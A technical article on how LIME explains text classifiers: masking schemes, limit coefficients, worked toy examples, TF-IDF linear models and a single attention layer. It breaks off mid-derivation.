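# Estimating a text model's expected prediction when words are masked, and what the error does to LIME explanations

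## Word masking, expected predictions and how LIME explains a text

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, usually with a probability. For example, it might label a film review positive with probability 0.85. Large classifiers compute this probability using millions of parameters, and nobody can work out the reasons for a single prediction by reading them. Some explanation methods therefore don't examine the inside of the model. They remove words from the text, run the model on what remains, and attribute the prediction to the words whose removal changes the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is among the most widely used of these methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier by fitting a simple linear model to its behaviour near one input.

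LIME gives the user a short list of words, each with a numerical coefficient. The coefficients are based on the model's average predictions over many versions of the text with words missing. Except for very simple models, nobody can compute these averages exactly for a text of ordinary length, so a LIME explanation nearly always relies on an approximation. The averages also depend on what it means for a word to be missing, which is easy to overlook.

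### What would the model predict without this word?

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs the probability that the three-word review "Not bad overall" is positive. The outputs below are invented, one for each set of words that could remain after masking.

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not bad overall | 0.85 |
| not bad | 0.80 |
| not overall | 0.40 |
| bad overall | 0.20 |
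| not | 0.30 |
| bad | 0.05 |
| overall | 0.60 |
| (none) | 0.50 |

Deleting "bad" from the complete review lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.40, so the word seems to make the prediction much more positive. Adding it to an empty text lowers the output from 0.50 to 0.05, so it seems to make the prediction more negative by the same amount. Both readings of the table are correct, because the effect of a word depends on which other words are present. Here it depends on them heavily, since "not" reverses "bad".

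A second ambiguity is what to put in the gap left by a removed word. Deleting "not" leaves "bad overall", which is a different opinion. One could instead put a neutral placeholder where "not" stood, or fill the gap with words that people might plausibly write there. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that remove parts of the input in different ways. Some set the missing part to zero or to a default value, some draw a substitute from a generative model, and some average over many substitutes. The paper sets one formal condition for proper removal, which is that the output must not depend on the removed value. This rules out blurring an image, for example, because blurring leaves traces of what was there. But deletion, a fixed placeholder and an average over substitutes can all meet the condition and still give three different predictions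 for the same gap, so the condition does not determine which one to use.

### Two averages

Each ambiguity has a natural remedy, which is to average over it. The two resulting averages are easy to confuse.

Some notation first. Let $d$ be the number of distinct words in the text and $f$ the model. The removed set $S$ contains the words taken out, $X$ is the masked text that results, and $f(X)$ is a masked prediction. The expectation over masks for a word $j$ is the average masked prediction over random choices of $S$, given that $j$ stays in the text. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, write it as

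$$E[f(X) \mid j \notin S].$$

For the three-word review the calculation is short. LIME always removes at least one word, so the complete review does not enter, and under LIME's way of drawing $S$ (described below) the three incomplete texts that contain a given word are equally likely. This gives

- for "not": (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.50
- for "bad": (0.80 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.35
- for "overall": (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.40

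The expectation over replacements deals with the gap instead. It holds $S$ fixed and averages the prediction over the words that could fill the empty places, each weighted by how likely it is given the words that remain. With a single word missing, it is

$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid \text{kept words}) \; f(\text{text with } w \text{ in the gap}).$$

Suppose $S$ contains only "not", so the remaining text is "___ bad overall", and the likely fillers are "not" with probability 0.6, "pretty" with 0.2 and "very" with 0.2. If the classifier gives the three completed reviews 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the expectation over replacements is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.54. Plain deletion gave 0.20. The expectation is much higher because "not" is the most likely filler, so the refilled text is often the original review.

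Covert and colleagues write this second average as $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $S$ is the set of kept features. Here $S$ always means the removed words, as in the mathematical work on LIME for text.

The two averages are different, but they can be combined. An analyst can delete the masked words, which is LIME's default, and average the predictions over masks. Alternatively, the analyst can compute the expected prediction over replacements for each mask, then average those expectations over masks. The choice of filler changes the prediction for each mask, while the choice of masks determines which predictions enter the average and how often.

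### LIME for text, step by step

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) gives the fullest account of the text version of LIME. It analyzes the default implementation with one simplification, noted below.

LIME first lists the distinct words in the text. A word that occurs ten times is listed once, and removing it deletes all ten occurrences.

LIME first draws the number of words to remove, $s$, uniformly from 1 to $d$. It then draws the set $S$ of words to remove, with every set of $s$ of the text's $d$ words equally likely. A masked version of a 50-word text is therefore as likely to lack two words as 25 or 48, whereas tossing a coin for each word would make most versions lack roughly half the words. Each word stays in the text with probability $(d-1)/(2d)$, slightly less than half.

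LIME repeats the draw $n$ times and runs the model on each masked text. For each one, it records the prediction $y_i$ and a row of ones and zeros $z_i$ that shows which words were present. For a classifier, $y_i$ is the probability of the class being explained, not the label.

The masked texts do not count equally. LIME measures how far each one lies from the original by the cosine distance between its row $z_i$ and a row of ones. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors, and for these rows it reduces to $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. The weight is then

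$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth, the setting that fixes how quickly a masked text loses weight as more words disappear. It makes no difference which words are missing, only how many. An online walk-through of the package, *LIME with code*, has a worked case with a newsgroup message of 51 distinct words. At the default bandwidth, a masked text that keeps 47 of them gets weight 0.99, one that keeps 18 gets 0.27, and one that keeps two gets 0.006. The code multiplies the distance by 100 before applying the formula, which is why the same default bandwidth appears as 25 in the software and 0.25 in the theoretical papers.

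LIME then fits a linear model that predicts $y_i$ from the presence or absence of each word. It uses weighted ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\,(y_i - \beta^{\top} z_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\beta$ also contains an intercept, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With thousands of masked texts and a few dozen distinct words, the penalty has little effect. Mardaoui and Garreau set it to zero in their analysis.

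Finally, LIME reports the words with the largest coefficients in absolute value. According to the linear fit, a word with a positive coefficient raises the predicted probability of the class, and a word with a negative coefficient lowers it.

For "Not bad overall", with the default bandwidth and a very large number of masked texts, LIME gives "not" a coefficient of 0.35, "bad" 0.14 and "overall" −0.04. The coefficient for "bad" is positive, even though its expectation over masks is low, because LIME gives more weight to texts missing only one word, such as "not bad". With equal weights for all masked texts, "bad" would get −0.12. The plain expectation over masks therefore describes LIME best when the bandwidth is large. In that case, for long texts, the limit coefficient (the value a coefficient approaches as $n$ grows) depends on the model almost entirely through these expectations.

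The fitted line also predicts 0.62 for the complete review, while the classifier gave 0.85. More sampling cannot close that gap, which remains even when every average behind the line is exact, because a sum of separate word effects cannot express "not" reversing "bad". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

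The standard settings, as the package's documentation (*lime package*) and the theoretical analyses give them, are these:

| Setting | Default for text |
|---|---|
| Number of masked texts, $n$ | 5,000 |
| Bandwidth | 25 in the code, 0.25 in the papers |
| Ridge penalty, $\lambda$ | 1 |
| Distance | cosine |
| Repeated words | all occurrences removed together |
| Words reported | at most 10 |

Versions of LIME differ in several details that matter when comparing results. The 2016 paper used the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, to select a fixed number of words, and then fitted ordinary least squares to the remaining words. When the user asks for more than six words, the current package ranks the words with a preliminary ridge fit, keeps the top ones, and fits again on those alone. Mardaoui and Garreau leave out word selection, so their results apply to a fit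 on all $d$ words. The package also places the unmasked text in the first row of the data, although the random draw can never produce it. With 5,000 rows, this extra row has little influence.

The way words are removed also varies. By default, the package deletes them. For classifiers that depend on word order, users can choose a mode that treats each occurrence of a word separately and replaces removed words with a placeholder string. Lopardo and colleagues, who analyse an attention-based network, define removal as replacing a word with the unknown-word token. Two papers that both use "LIME" may therefore give the classifier quite different texts.

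Later comparisons also need Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the word is added to those before it, taken over all possible orderings of the words. The values add up to the difference between the prediction for the complete text and the prediction with every word missing. For the invented review, they are 0.24 for "not", 0.02 for "bad" and 0.09 for "overall", which sum to 0.35. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, showed that a linear regression of LIME's form returns exactly these values if one changes the weights and drops the penalty. Shapley values are computed from the same masked predictions as LIME, so any error in those predictions affects both.

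### Bias, variance and three sources of error

An estimate can go wrong in two ways. It may scatter from one run to the next, or it may settle on the wrong value. Variance measures the scatter, and bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true value. The two combine in a simple identity:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

More samples reduce the variance of an average. They do nothing about a bias that is built into each sample.

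For the masked versions of the invented review that keep "not", the predictions 0.80, 0.40 and 0.30 have a standard deviation of 0.22. An average over ten such texts would typically differ from the true average of 0.50 by about 0.07. In a default run of 5,000 masked texts, roughly 1,670 keep "not", and the typical error falls to about 0.005. Halving the error takes four times as many model calls.

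Sampling variance, the spread that comes from the random choice of masks (or of replacement words), is unavoidable for real texts because the masks are too numerous to list. The newsgroup message with 51 distinct words has more than two quadrillion possible removed sets, of which LIME tries 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" on the ground that distant samples carry little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested this by running LIME 100 times on the same input. For one newsgroup message the same three words came out every time, but for messages from a classifier of atheist and Christian posts the chosen words could change between runs. So the down-weighting that Ribeiro and colleagues relied on does not guarantee a repeatable list. (Zhang and colleagues also count sensitivity to LIME's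 settings, and differences between documents in how credible the model looks, as forms of uncertainty. Neither is an error in estimating an average.)

An analyst who knows the model's internals can derive a formula for the expected prediction instead of sampling. Mardaoui and Garreau derive exact formulas for models that only check whether certain words are present. For anything closer to a modern language model, the algebra becomes too hard and the formula has to drop terms. Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximation of this kind for a single attention layer and prove it for long documents under added assumptions. A formula has no sampling variance because it returns the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong because of approximation bias, so its repeatability is not evidence of accuracy.

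The choice of what replaces a masked word causes error that neither a better formula nor a larger sample removes. For "bad overall", deletion gave 0.20 and refilling gave 0.54. Changing only that prediction moves LIME's coefficients for "not", "bad" and "overall" at the default bandwidth from 0.35, 0.14 and −0.04 to 0.29, 0.34 and 0.16, so "bad" replaces "not" as the most important word in the review. Running LIME on five million masked texts instead of 5,000 would only estimate each set of coefficients more precisely.

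Whether this difference is a bias depends on what the explanation is for. The classifier outputs exactly 0.20 for the fragment, so that value suits an explanation of how it reacts to fragments. If the explanation is meant to show what the classifier would predict on average when the first word is hidden, 0.54 is the better value, provided the probabilities of the fillers are right. Those probabilities have to come from another model, typically a masked language model such as BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words from the words around them, and its errors also affect the average. Deletion can be unreliable because half of LIME's masked texts lack more than about half their distinct words, and a classifier trained on whole reviews may not have been trained on anything similar. Such out-of-distribution inputs can produce erratic outputs even from a model that works well on ordinary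 text, and LIME's regression treats those outputs as evidence about the words.

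## What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the differences between LIME runs on the same text and model die away as the number of masked texts grows. Provided the model's output is bounded, as a probability is, each coefficient approaches a fixed number, its limit coefficient, which depends only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. (The number of masked texts that their proof requires is another matter, and far above what anyone uses.)

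So a LIME run estimates a definite limit. For simple models, one can work out this limit by hand and check whether it describes the model fairly, without sampling noise. Garreau and Luxburg did this for linear models on tabular data in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) covers the default tabular version and other kinds of model. Text needed a new calculation because LIME draws its masks differently for text.

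### From a fitted line to a fixed limit

Leave the ridge penalty aside for a moment. LIME's fit is then weighted least squares, which has a standard solution. Put the $n$ masked texts in a matrix $Z$, one row each, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the ones and zeros that mark which words are present. Let $W$ be the diagonal matrix of the weights $\pi_i$ and $y$ the list of masked predictions. Then

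$$\hat\beta_n = (Z^{\top} W Z)^{-1} Z^{\top} W y .$$

Dividing both $Z^{\top} W Z$ and $Z^{\top} W y$ by $n$ leaves the answer unchanged and turns each of them into an average over the masked texts. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach their expected values, $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$, so the coefficients approach

$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\Gamma, \qquad \Sigma = E[\pi\, z z^{\top}], \qquad \Gamma = E[\pi\, z\, f(X)],$$

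where $z$ is a random row of $Z$, $\pi$ its weight and $X$ the masked text it describes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes this population version as the definition of LIME, with an expected squared error in place of a sum over samples.

The model affects the limiting coefficients only through $\Gamma$, which holds its average masked predictions. The entries of $\Sigma$ are the average weight of a masked text, the same average with the weight counted as zero unless word $j$ is present, and the same average with it counted as zero unless words $j$ and $k$ are both present. LIME's random draw treats all words alike, so these entries take only three different values, whatever the text's length, and Mardaoui and Garreau could invert the matrix exactly.

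The ridge penalty adds $\lambda/n$ to the diagonal of the averaged matrix, which is 0.0002 with the defaults $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 5{,}000$. For a long text at the default bandwidth, the eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ that governs differences between words' coefficients is about 0.084, so the penalty shrinks those differences by a negligible amount, roughly 0.2%. With only 50 masked texts, the shrinkage would be about 19%. Mardaoui and Garreau saw the theory overshoot LIME's output for a linear model when they cut the sample to 50, and they suspected the penalty was the cause.

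### Where the 3 comes from

The exact limit is a long expression in $d$ and the bandwidth. It becomes readable when the bandwidth is very large, so that all masked texts count equally, and the text has many distinct words:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\,E[f(X)\mid j\notin S] \;-\; \frac{3}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} E[f(X)\mid k\notin S].$$

The first term is three times the expectation over masks for word $j$, and the second is three times the average of those expectations over all the words. A word therefore gets a high coefficient when keeping it raises the average prediction more than keeping a typical word in the text does. If every word raises the prediction by the same amount, their coefficients are all zero. Lopardo and colleagues start from this formula in their calculation for an attention layer. Mardaoui and Garreau give it "up to a numerical constant" in their main text, omitting the 3, and include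 the 3 in their supplement.

The constant comes from LIME's way of drawing masks. LIME picks the number of words to remove uniformly, so in a long text the removed fraction $t$ is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Given $t$, a particular set of $p$ words survives with probability about $(1-t)^p$. Averaging over $t$ gives

$$P(p \text{ given words all stay}) \approx \int_0^1 (1-t)^p\,dt = \frac{1}{p+1}.$$

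The probability that $p$ given words all stay is exactly $(d-p)/((p+1)d)$. One word stays about half the time, and two words both stay about a third of the time. If each word were kept or removed independently with equal probability, both would stay only a quarter of the time. The probability is higher under LIME because when one word stays, LIME is more likely to have removed few words in that draw, so the other is more likely to stay too.

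Now let $z_j$ be 1 if word $j$ is present and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$, and the covariance of two such indicators is $\tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. Write $c_j$ for the covariance between $z_j$ and the masked prediction. Least squares requires, for every word $j$,

$$\tfrac14\beta_j + \tfrac1{12}\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_k = c_j, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tfrac16\beta_j + \tfrac1{12}\sum_{k}\beta_k = c_j .$$

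If we average this equation over all $d$ words and drop a term that shrinks like $1/d$, we find that the coefficients add up to about $12\bar c$, where $\bar c$ is the average of the $c_j$. Substituting this sum back into the equation gives $\beta_j \approx 6(c_j - \bar c)$. Since word $j$ is present half the time, $c_j = \tfrac12\left(E[f(X)\mid j\notin S] - E[f(X)]\right)$. When we substitute this into the formula for $\beta_j$, the overall mean $E[f(X)]$ cancels and the factor in front becomes $6 \times \tfrac12 = 3$.

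The limit depends heavily on how the masks are drawn, as the image version of LIME shows. Image LIME cuts the picture into patches and switches each one on or off by an independent coin toss, so the covariances between patches are zero. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) obtained $2\left(E[f(X)\mid z_j=1] - E[f(X)]\right)$ as the large-bandwidth limit of the coefficient for patch $j$. This compares the mean prediction when the patch is on with the overall mean prediction, whereas text LIME compares each word with the other words.

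### Short texts and ordinary bandwidths

The formula with the 3 requires many masked texts with a weak penalty, many distinct words, and a large bandwidth. LIME's defaults meet the first condition for texts of a few dozen distinct words.

Short texts are a mild problem for the formula. At very large bandwidth, in a text with $d$ distinct words, the difference between two words' coefficients is exactly $3(d-1)/(d+1)$ times the difference between their expectations over masks. For 35 distinct words the multiplier is 2.83, close enough to the formula's 3. For three words it is 1.5, which is why the formula does badly on "Not bad overall". It orders the three words correctly but overstates the size of each coefficient, giving 0.25 for "not", −0.20 for "bad" and −0.05 for "overall", where the exact equal-weight coefficients are 0.11, −0.12 and −0.04.

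The bandwidth matters more. At the default of 0.25, the averages in the formula give more weight to texts missing few words, and for a long text the multiplier on them is about 4.2 instead of 3. Because the averages change, the ranking of the words can change too, and a coefficient can even change sign with the bandwidth, as the one for "bad" does in the three-word review.

### Models that look for particular words

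If a model outputs 1 when the word "food" is present and 0 otherwise, a good explanation would give "food" a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. The expectation in the formula is 1 given that "food" stays. Given that some other word stays, it is the chance that "food" stays too, about $\tfrac13 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. Nearly all the words in the average are other words, so "food" gets $3(1 - \tfrac23) = 1$ and the rest get 0. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that this result is exact at any bandwidth, because a linear function fits the model perfectly.

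Suppose instead that the model outputs 1 only if both "not" and "good" are present. If "not" stays, the expected output is again $\tfrac23$, the chance that "good" also stays. If an unrelated word stays, the expected output is the chance that all three words stay divided by the chance that the unrelated word does, or $\tfrac14/\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. "Not" and "good" therefore each have a coefficient of $3(\tfrac23 - \tfrac12) = \tfrac12$.

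The same steps for a model that needs $p$ words together give each of them

$$3\left(\frac{2}{p+1} - \frac{2}{p+2}\right) = \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)} .$$

The next table compares this with the default bandwidth in a long text, masks drawn by independent coin tosses (again with equal weights), and the Shapley value.

| Words the model needs | LIME, large bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth | Coin-toss masks | Shapley value |
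|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The coin-toss column follows the rule $1/2^{p-1}$, which Garreau and Mardaoui derived for a detector whose shape spans $p$ image patches. Five LIME runs on a handwritten digit matched it. Text LIME's sampling gives long phrases larger coefficients than coin tosses do, because it produces nearly complete texts far more often.

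All four columns describe the same models, but only the Shapley values always add up to 1, the difference between the output with all the words and with none. For a model that needs five words, LIME's coefficients add up to 0.71 at large bandwidth and 1.18 at the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, treats LIME as a family of methods whose attributions depend on the mask distribution and weighting, and notes that LIME's usual weighting doesn't satisfy the axioms behind Shapley values. A coefficient of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how LIME drew and weighted the masks. It generally isn't the amount by which the prediction would fall if the word were removed, which is 1 in the three-word case.

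Words that the model ignores get coefficients near zero, but not always exactly zero. Tabular LIME provably gives zero to a feature the model doesn't use, and Mardaoui and Garreau reported that they could not prove the same for text. It is false for a three-word text and a model that outputs 1 only when the first two words are both present. LIME always removes at least one word, so whenever the third word is present, one of the first two is missing and the output is 0. With all samples weighted equally, the third word gets −1/6 and the other two get 1/3 each. The effect shrinks quickly as texts get longer, and in a text of 30 distinct words the unused ones get about −0.001.

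### What a coefficient of one half hides

At large bandwidth, LIME's coefficients for "not" and "good" converge to one half each for three different models. The first model outputs 1 only if both words are present, the second outputs 1 if either is present, and the third adds half a point for each word present. The words interact in the first two models but have separate effects in the third. The limits differ only in the intercept, which is not part of the list of words that the user reads.

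At the default bandwidth, the two models do get different coefficients, 0.63 for each word when the model needs both words and 0.37 when it needs either. A reader who has only the explanation still can't tell how the model combines the words, because a model that added 0.63 for each word would produce the same coefficients as the first.

A word can get a limit coefficient near zero even when the model's output depends on it. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present, and 0 otherwise. At large bandwidth, each word's limit coefficient is about zero, because adding either word raises the output as often as it lowers it. At the default bandwidth, each gets about −0.27. Negation behaves a little like this, since adding "not" makes "bad" more positive and "good" more negative.

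Other kinds of explanation can show such combinations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes Anchors, a method that returns rules instead of weights. For a sentiment model, the rules might be that "not bad" indicates a positive review and "not good" a negative one.

### Sums of models and decision trees

The limit $\Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$ is linear in the model, because $\Sigma$ ignores the model and $\Gamma$ is an average of its outputs. If a model is the sum of two others, $f + g$, then

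$$\beta^{f+g} = \beta^f + \beta^g .$$

LIME's coefficients depend linearly on the model's output at any bandwidth and any text length, so this result applies much more widely than the formula with the 3. Doubling the model's output doubles every coefficient, and adding a constant to it changes only the intercept. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME on two random forests and on their sum, and the coefficients added up as predicted, apart from sampling noise.

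Two practical details limit the use of this property. It applies to the output that LIME explains, which is normally a probability. A logistic regression adds up word scores and then converts the total nonlinearly to a probability between 0 and 1, so the explanation of the probability isn't the sum of the explanations of the scores. The property can also fail because of the selection step in the LIME package, which may select different words for $f + g$ than for $f$ and for $g$.

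Where it does apply, linearity takes the theory from single phrases to whole decision trees. Mardaoui and Garreau's main example outputs 1 if the text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ marking the presence of those words, the tree is

$$z_1 + (1 - z_1)z_2 z_3 \;=\; z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3 .$$

Each piece is a model from the table. At large bandwidth, "food" gets 1 from the first piece and −0.3 from the last, for a total of 0.7. "About" and "everything" each get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. At the default bandwidth, for a long text, the coefficients are about 0.57 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the other two. The word at the root of the tree has by far the largest coefficient, which seems right, because "food" determines the prediction on its own and each of the others needs another word to do so.

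To check the theory, Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, using default settings but no word selection. The coefficients clustered around the predicted values. The three words in the tree stood out, and the others had coefficients near zero. The agreement also held at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35, and for a larger tree that used "bad" in two places and accordingly gave it more weight. With only 50 masked texts, the coefficients varied wildly from run to run.

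These checks are strong evidence that the limit is correct and that 5,000 masked texts are enough to bring LIME's coefficients close to it for small trees. They don't test the large-bandwidth formula, because for trees Mardaoui and Garreau used the exact expression at the actual bandwidth.

### Linear models on TF-IDF features

The analysis of a harder case, a linear model on TF-IDF features, does use the large-bandwidth approximation. Many older text classifiers turn a text into these features (term frequency times inverse document frequency). Each word's feature is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words found in few documents. The software then rescales the features so that their squares add up to 1. The linear model multiplies each feature $\phi_j$ by a learned coefficient $a_j$ and adds up the results.

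One might expect LIME to return $a_j\phi_j$, the word's contribution to the total. Mardaoui and Garreau derived

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\; a_j\, \phi_j .$$

The factor is above 1 because the features are rescaled to keep their sum of squares at 1, so when LIME deletes words, the features of the remaining ones grow. If the deleted words contributed a share $H$ of that sum, the feature of a remaining word $j$ rises from $\phi_j$ to $\phi_j/\sqrt{1-H}$. The average of $H$ is about 1/3 given that word $j$ stays, and about 1/4 given that $j$ and one other word stay. Mardaoui and Garreau substitute these averages directly for $H$, which gives growth factors of 1.22 and 1.15. The large-bandwidth formula then gives $3 \times 1.22 - 2 \times 1.15 = 1.36$, where the 2 is 3 times the two-thirds chance that $j$ stays when another word does.

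The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the ranking. A word matters in the explanation if its coefficient in the model and its feature value in the text are both large, as one would want.

Mardaoui and Garreau tested the formula with 100 LIME runs on a Yelp review of 29 distinct words, using a linear model with randomly drawn coefficients. The formula matched LIME's coefficients very well, which they found surprising because the derivation assumes a very large bandwidth and the runs used the default. The match was as good at a bandwidth of 0.35, but at 0.05 the formula's values were too large.

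Part of the surprise goes away when one looks at the shortcut with the square root. The average of $1/\sqrt{1-H}$ is larger than $1/\sqrt{1-H}$ evaluated at the average $H$, as Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge; they found a correction unnecessary in their experiments. For a long text in which no single word dominates the features, the averages can be worked out without the shortcut:

| Bandwidth | Factor without the shortcut |
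|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 (default) | 1.31 |
| 0.35 | 1.39 |
| very large | 1.60 |

So the correct large-bandwidth factor is 1.6, which would overstate LIME's coefficients at the default setting by about a fifth. The shortcut lowers it to 1.36, which happens to fall between the correct values for 0.25 and 0.35, the two bandwidths where the experiments matched. At a bandwidth of 0.05, the correct factor is 1.06, so 1.36 is too high by more than a quarter. Mardaoui and Garreau also suspected the ridge penalty at that bandwidth, but it would account for only two or three percentage points of the excess.

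The figure of 1.36 is thus a fair rule of thumb near the default bandwidth, but partly because it contains two errors with opposite signs. Its accuracy is little reason to use the large-bandwidth formula for the size of coefficients in general. For a pair of words, that formula gives 0.50, while the limit at the default bandwidth is 0.63. For three words, it gives 0.30, while the limit is 0.43.

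## Computing the expected prediction by formula for one attention layer

Deleting a word from a TF-IDF text changes the features of all the other words, which complicated the calculation for linear models. Attention, the core mechanism of the transformer networks behind modern language models, has the same property. Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless derived a formula for LIME's limit coefficients in a network with a single attention layer. They start from the large-bandwidth formula with the 3, so they need to find the expectation over masks, $E[f(X)\mid j\notin S]$, for each word $j$.

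The paper's central step, which replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, works well for long texts. But the final formula has the wrong constant and is missing a term. The same method can be used to correct both errors.

### Attention as a weighted average

The network has a fixed number of positions, $T_{\max}$, and each word of the text occupies one of them. For the word at position $t$ it computes a positive attention score $g_t$ and a value $v_t$. The score is

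$$g_t = \exp\left(q^{\top}k_t/\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}\right),$$

where $k_t$ is a vector computed from the word and its position (its key), $q$ is a vector belonging to a special classification token (the query), and $d_{\text{att}}$ is the length of both. The output is an average of the values, weighted by the scores:

$$f = \frac{\sum_t g_t v_t}{\sum_u g_u} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{g_t}{\sum_u g_u}.$$

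The shares $\alpha_t$ are the attention weights, and they add up to 1. In the full model, each value is a vector that a final linear layer turns into a number, written here as $v_t$. The model averages the outputs of several such units, called heads, but LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so a formula for one head is enough. The model classifies a text as positive if $f$ is above zero, so the formula explains a raw score, not a probability.

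Suppose three words have scores 1, 1 and 4 and values 2, −1 and 0.5. The output is (2 − 1 + 2)/6 = 0.5, and the first word has an attention weight of 1/6. Masking the third word replaces it with the unknown-word token, which has score 1 and value 0 in this example. The output becomes (2 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and the first word's attention weight doubles to 1/3, although its score and value are unchanged.

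So a random mask affects both halves of the fraction. Write $g_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ for the score and value of the unknown-word token at position $t$. In a masked text, the score $G_t$ and value $V_t$ at that position are $g_t$ and $v_t$ if the word stays, and $g_{h,t}$ and $v_{h,t}$ if it goes. The masked prediction is

$$f(X) = \frac{\sum_t G_t V_t}{\sum_u G_u},$$

with a random numerator and a random denominator that depend on the same mask. The average of such a fraction has no simple exact expression.

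When a text has fewer than $T_{\max}$ words, the model also fills the empty positions with the unknown-word token, as Lopardo and colleagues specify in slides from January 2025. The weighted average includes this padding like any other token, and LIME never alters it.

### The approximated conditional expectation

Lopardo and colleagues assume that all the words in the text are distinct, so that LIME masks each position separately. They then fix the number $s$ of removed words. If word $j$ stays and $s$ of the other $d-1$ words go, each of those others stays with probability $1 - s/(d-1)$. Write $r$ for the removed share $s/(d-1)$. The average denominator is then close to

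$$D(r) = (1-r)\sum_u g_u + r\sum_u g_{h,u},$$

which moves from the total score of the complete text to the total score of a text with every word masked. (It is not exactly the average, because word $j$ itself is certain to stay. Lopardo and colleagues ignore that difference, which is at most a constant against a total that grows with $T_{\max}$.)

The numerator is easier, since it can be handled one position at a time. Word $j$ stays by assumption and contributes exactly $g_j v_j$. Any other position $t$ contributes $(1-r)\,g_t v_t + r\,g_{h,t}v_{h,t}$ on average. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives, for a fixed $s$,

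$$E_s[A_t V_t \mid j\notin S] \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{g_t v_t}{D(r)} & \text{if word } j \text{ is at position } t,\\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-r)\,g_t v_t + r\,g_{h,t}v_{h,t}}{D(r)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A_t = G_t/\sum_u G_u$ is the random attention weight. Averaged over $s$, this is their Proposition B.1.

The method is accurate because it fixes $s$ first. Much of the variation in the denominator comes from the number of words removed, and once that number is fixed, only the choice of words varies. Mardaoui and Garreau's shortcut for TF-IDF features skipped this step, so it did not give the correct factor.

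To get a LIME coefficient, one subtracts the typical word's expectation from word $j$'s. At position $j$ the difference between the two cases above is $r\,(g_j v_j - g_{h,j}v_{h,j})/D(r)$. At every other position the two agree, apart from a negligible contribution from that position's own word. Lopardo and colleagues give each value of $s$ the same weight, so for a long text the sum over $s$ becomes an integral over $r$ from 0 to 1:

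$$\beta_j \approx 3\,(g_j v_j - g_{h,j}v_{h,j})\int_0^1 \frac{r\,dr}{D(r)}.$$

They assume that the text fills only a small part of the available positions, with $d = T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon$ below 1. Most of the denominator is then padding, $D(r)$ hardly changes with $r$, and the integral is close to $1/2$ divided by the total score. This gives their Theorem 5.1, written here for one head:

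$$\beta_j \approx \tfrac32\left(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha_{h,j}v_{h,j}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_{h,j}$ is the attention weight that the unknown-word token would have at position $j$ in a text made up only of such tokens. The coefficient is proportional to the word's attention weight times its value, minus the same product for the unknown-word token that replaces it.

### How wrong is a ratio of averages?

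In the earlier example, the three words have scores of 1, 1 and 4, the unknown word has a score of 1, and there is no padding. Suppose the first word stays and LIME removes one of the other two. Removing the second word gives a total score of 6, and removing the third gives 3. The first word's average attention weight is therefore (1/6 + 1/3)/2 = 0.25. The shortcut uses the average total, 4.5, and gives 1/4.5 = 0.222, which is 11% too low.

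For a general numerator $X$ and denominator $Y$, a second-order expansion shows where the error comes from:

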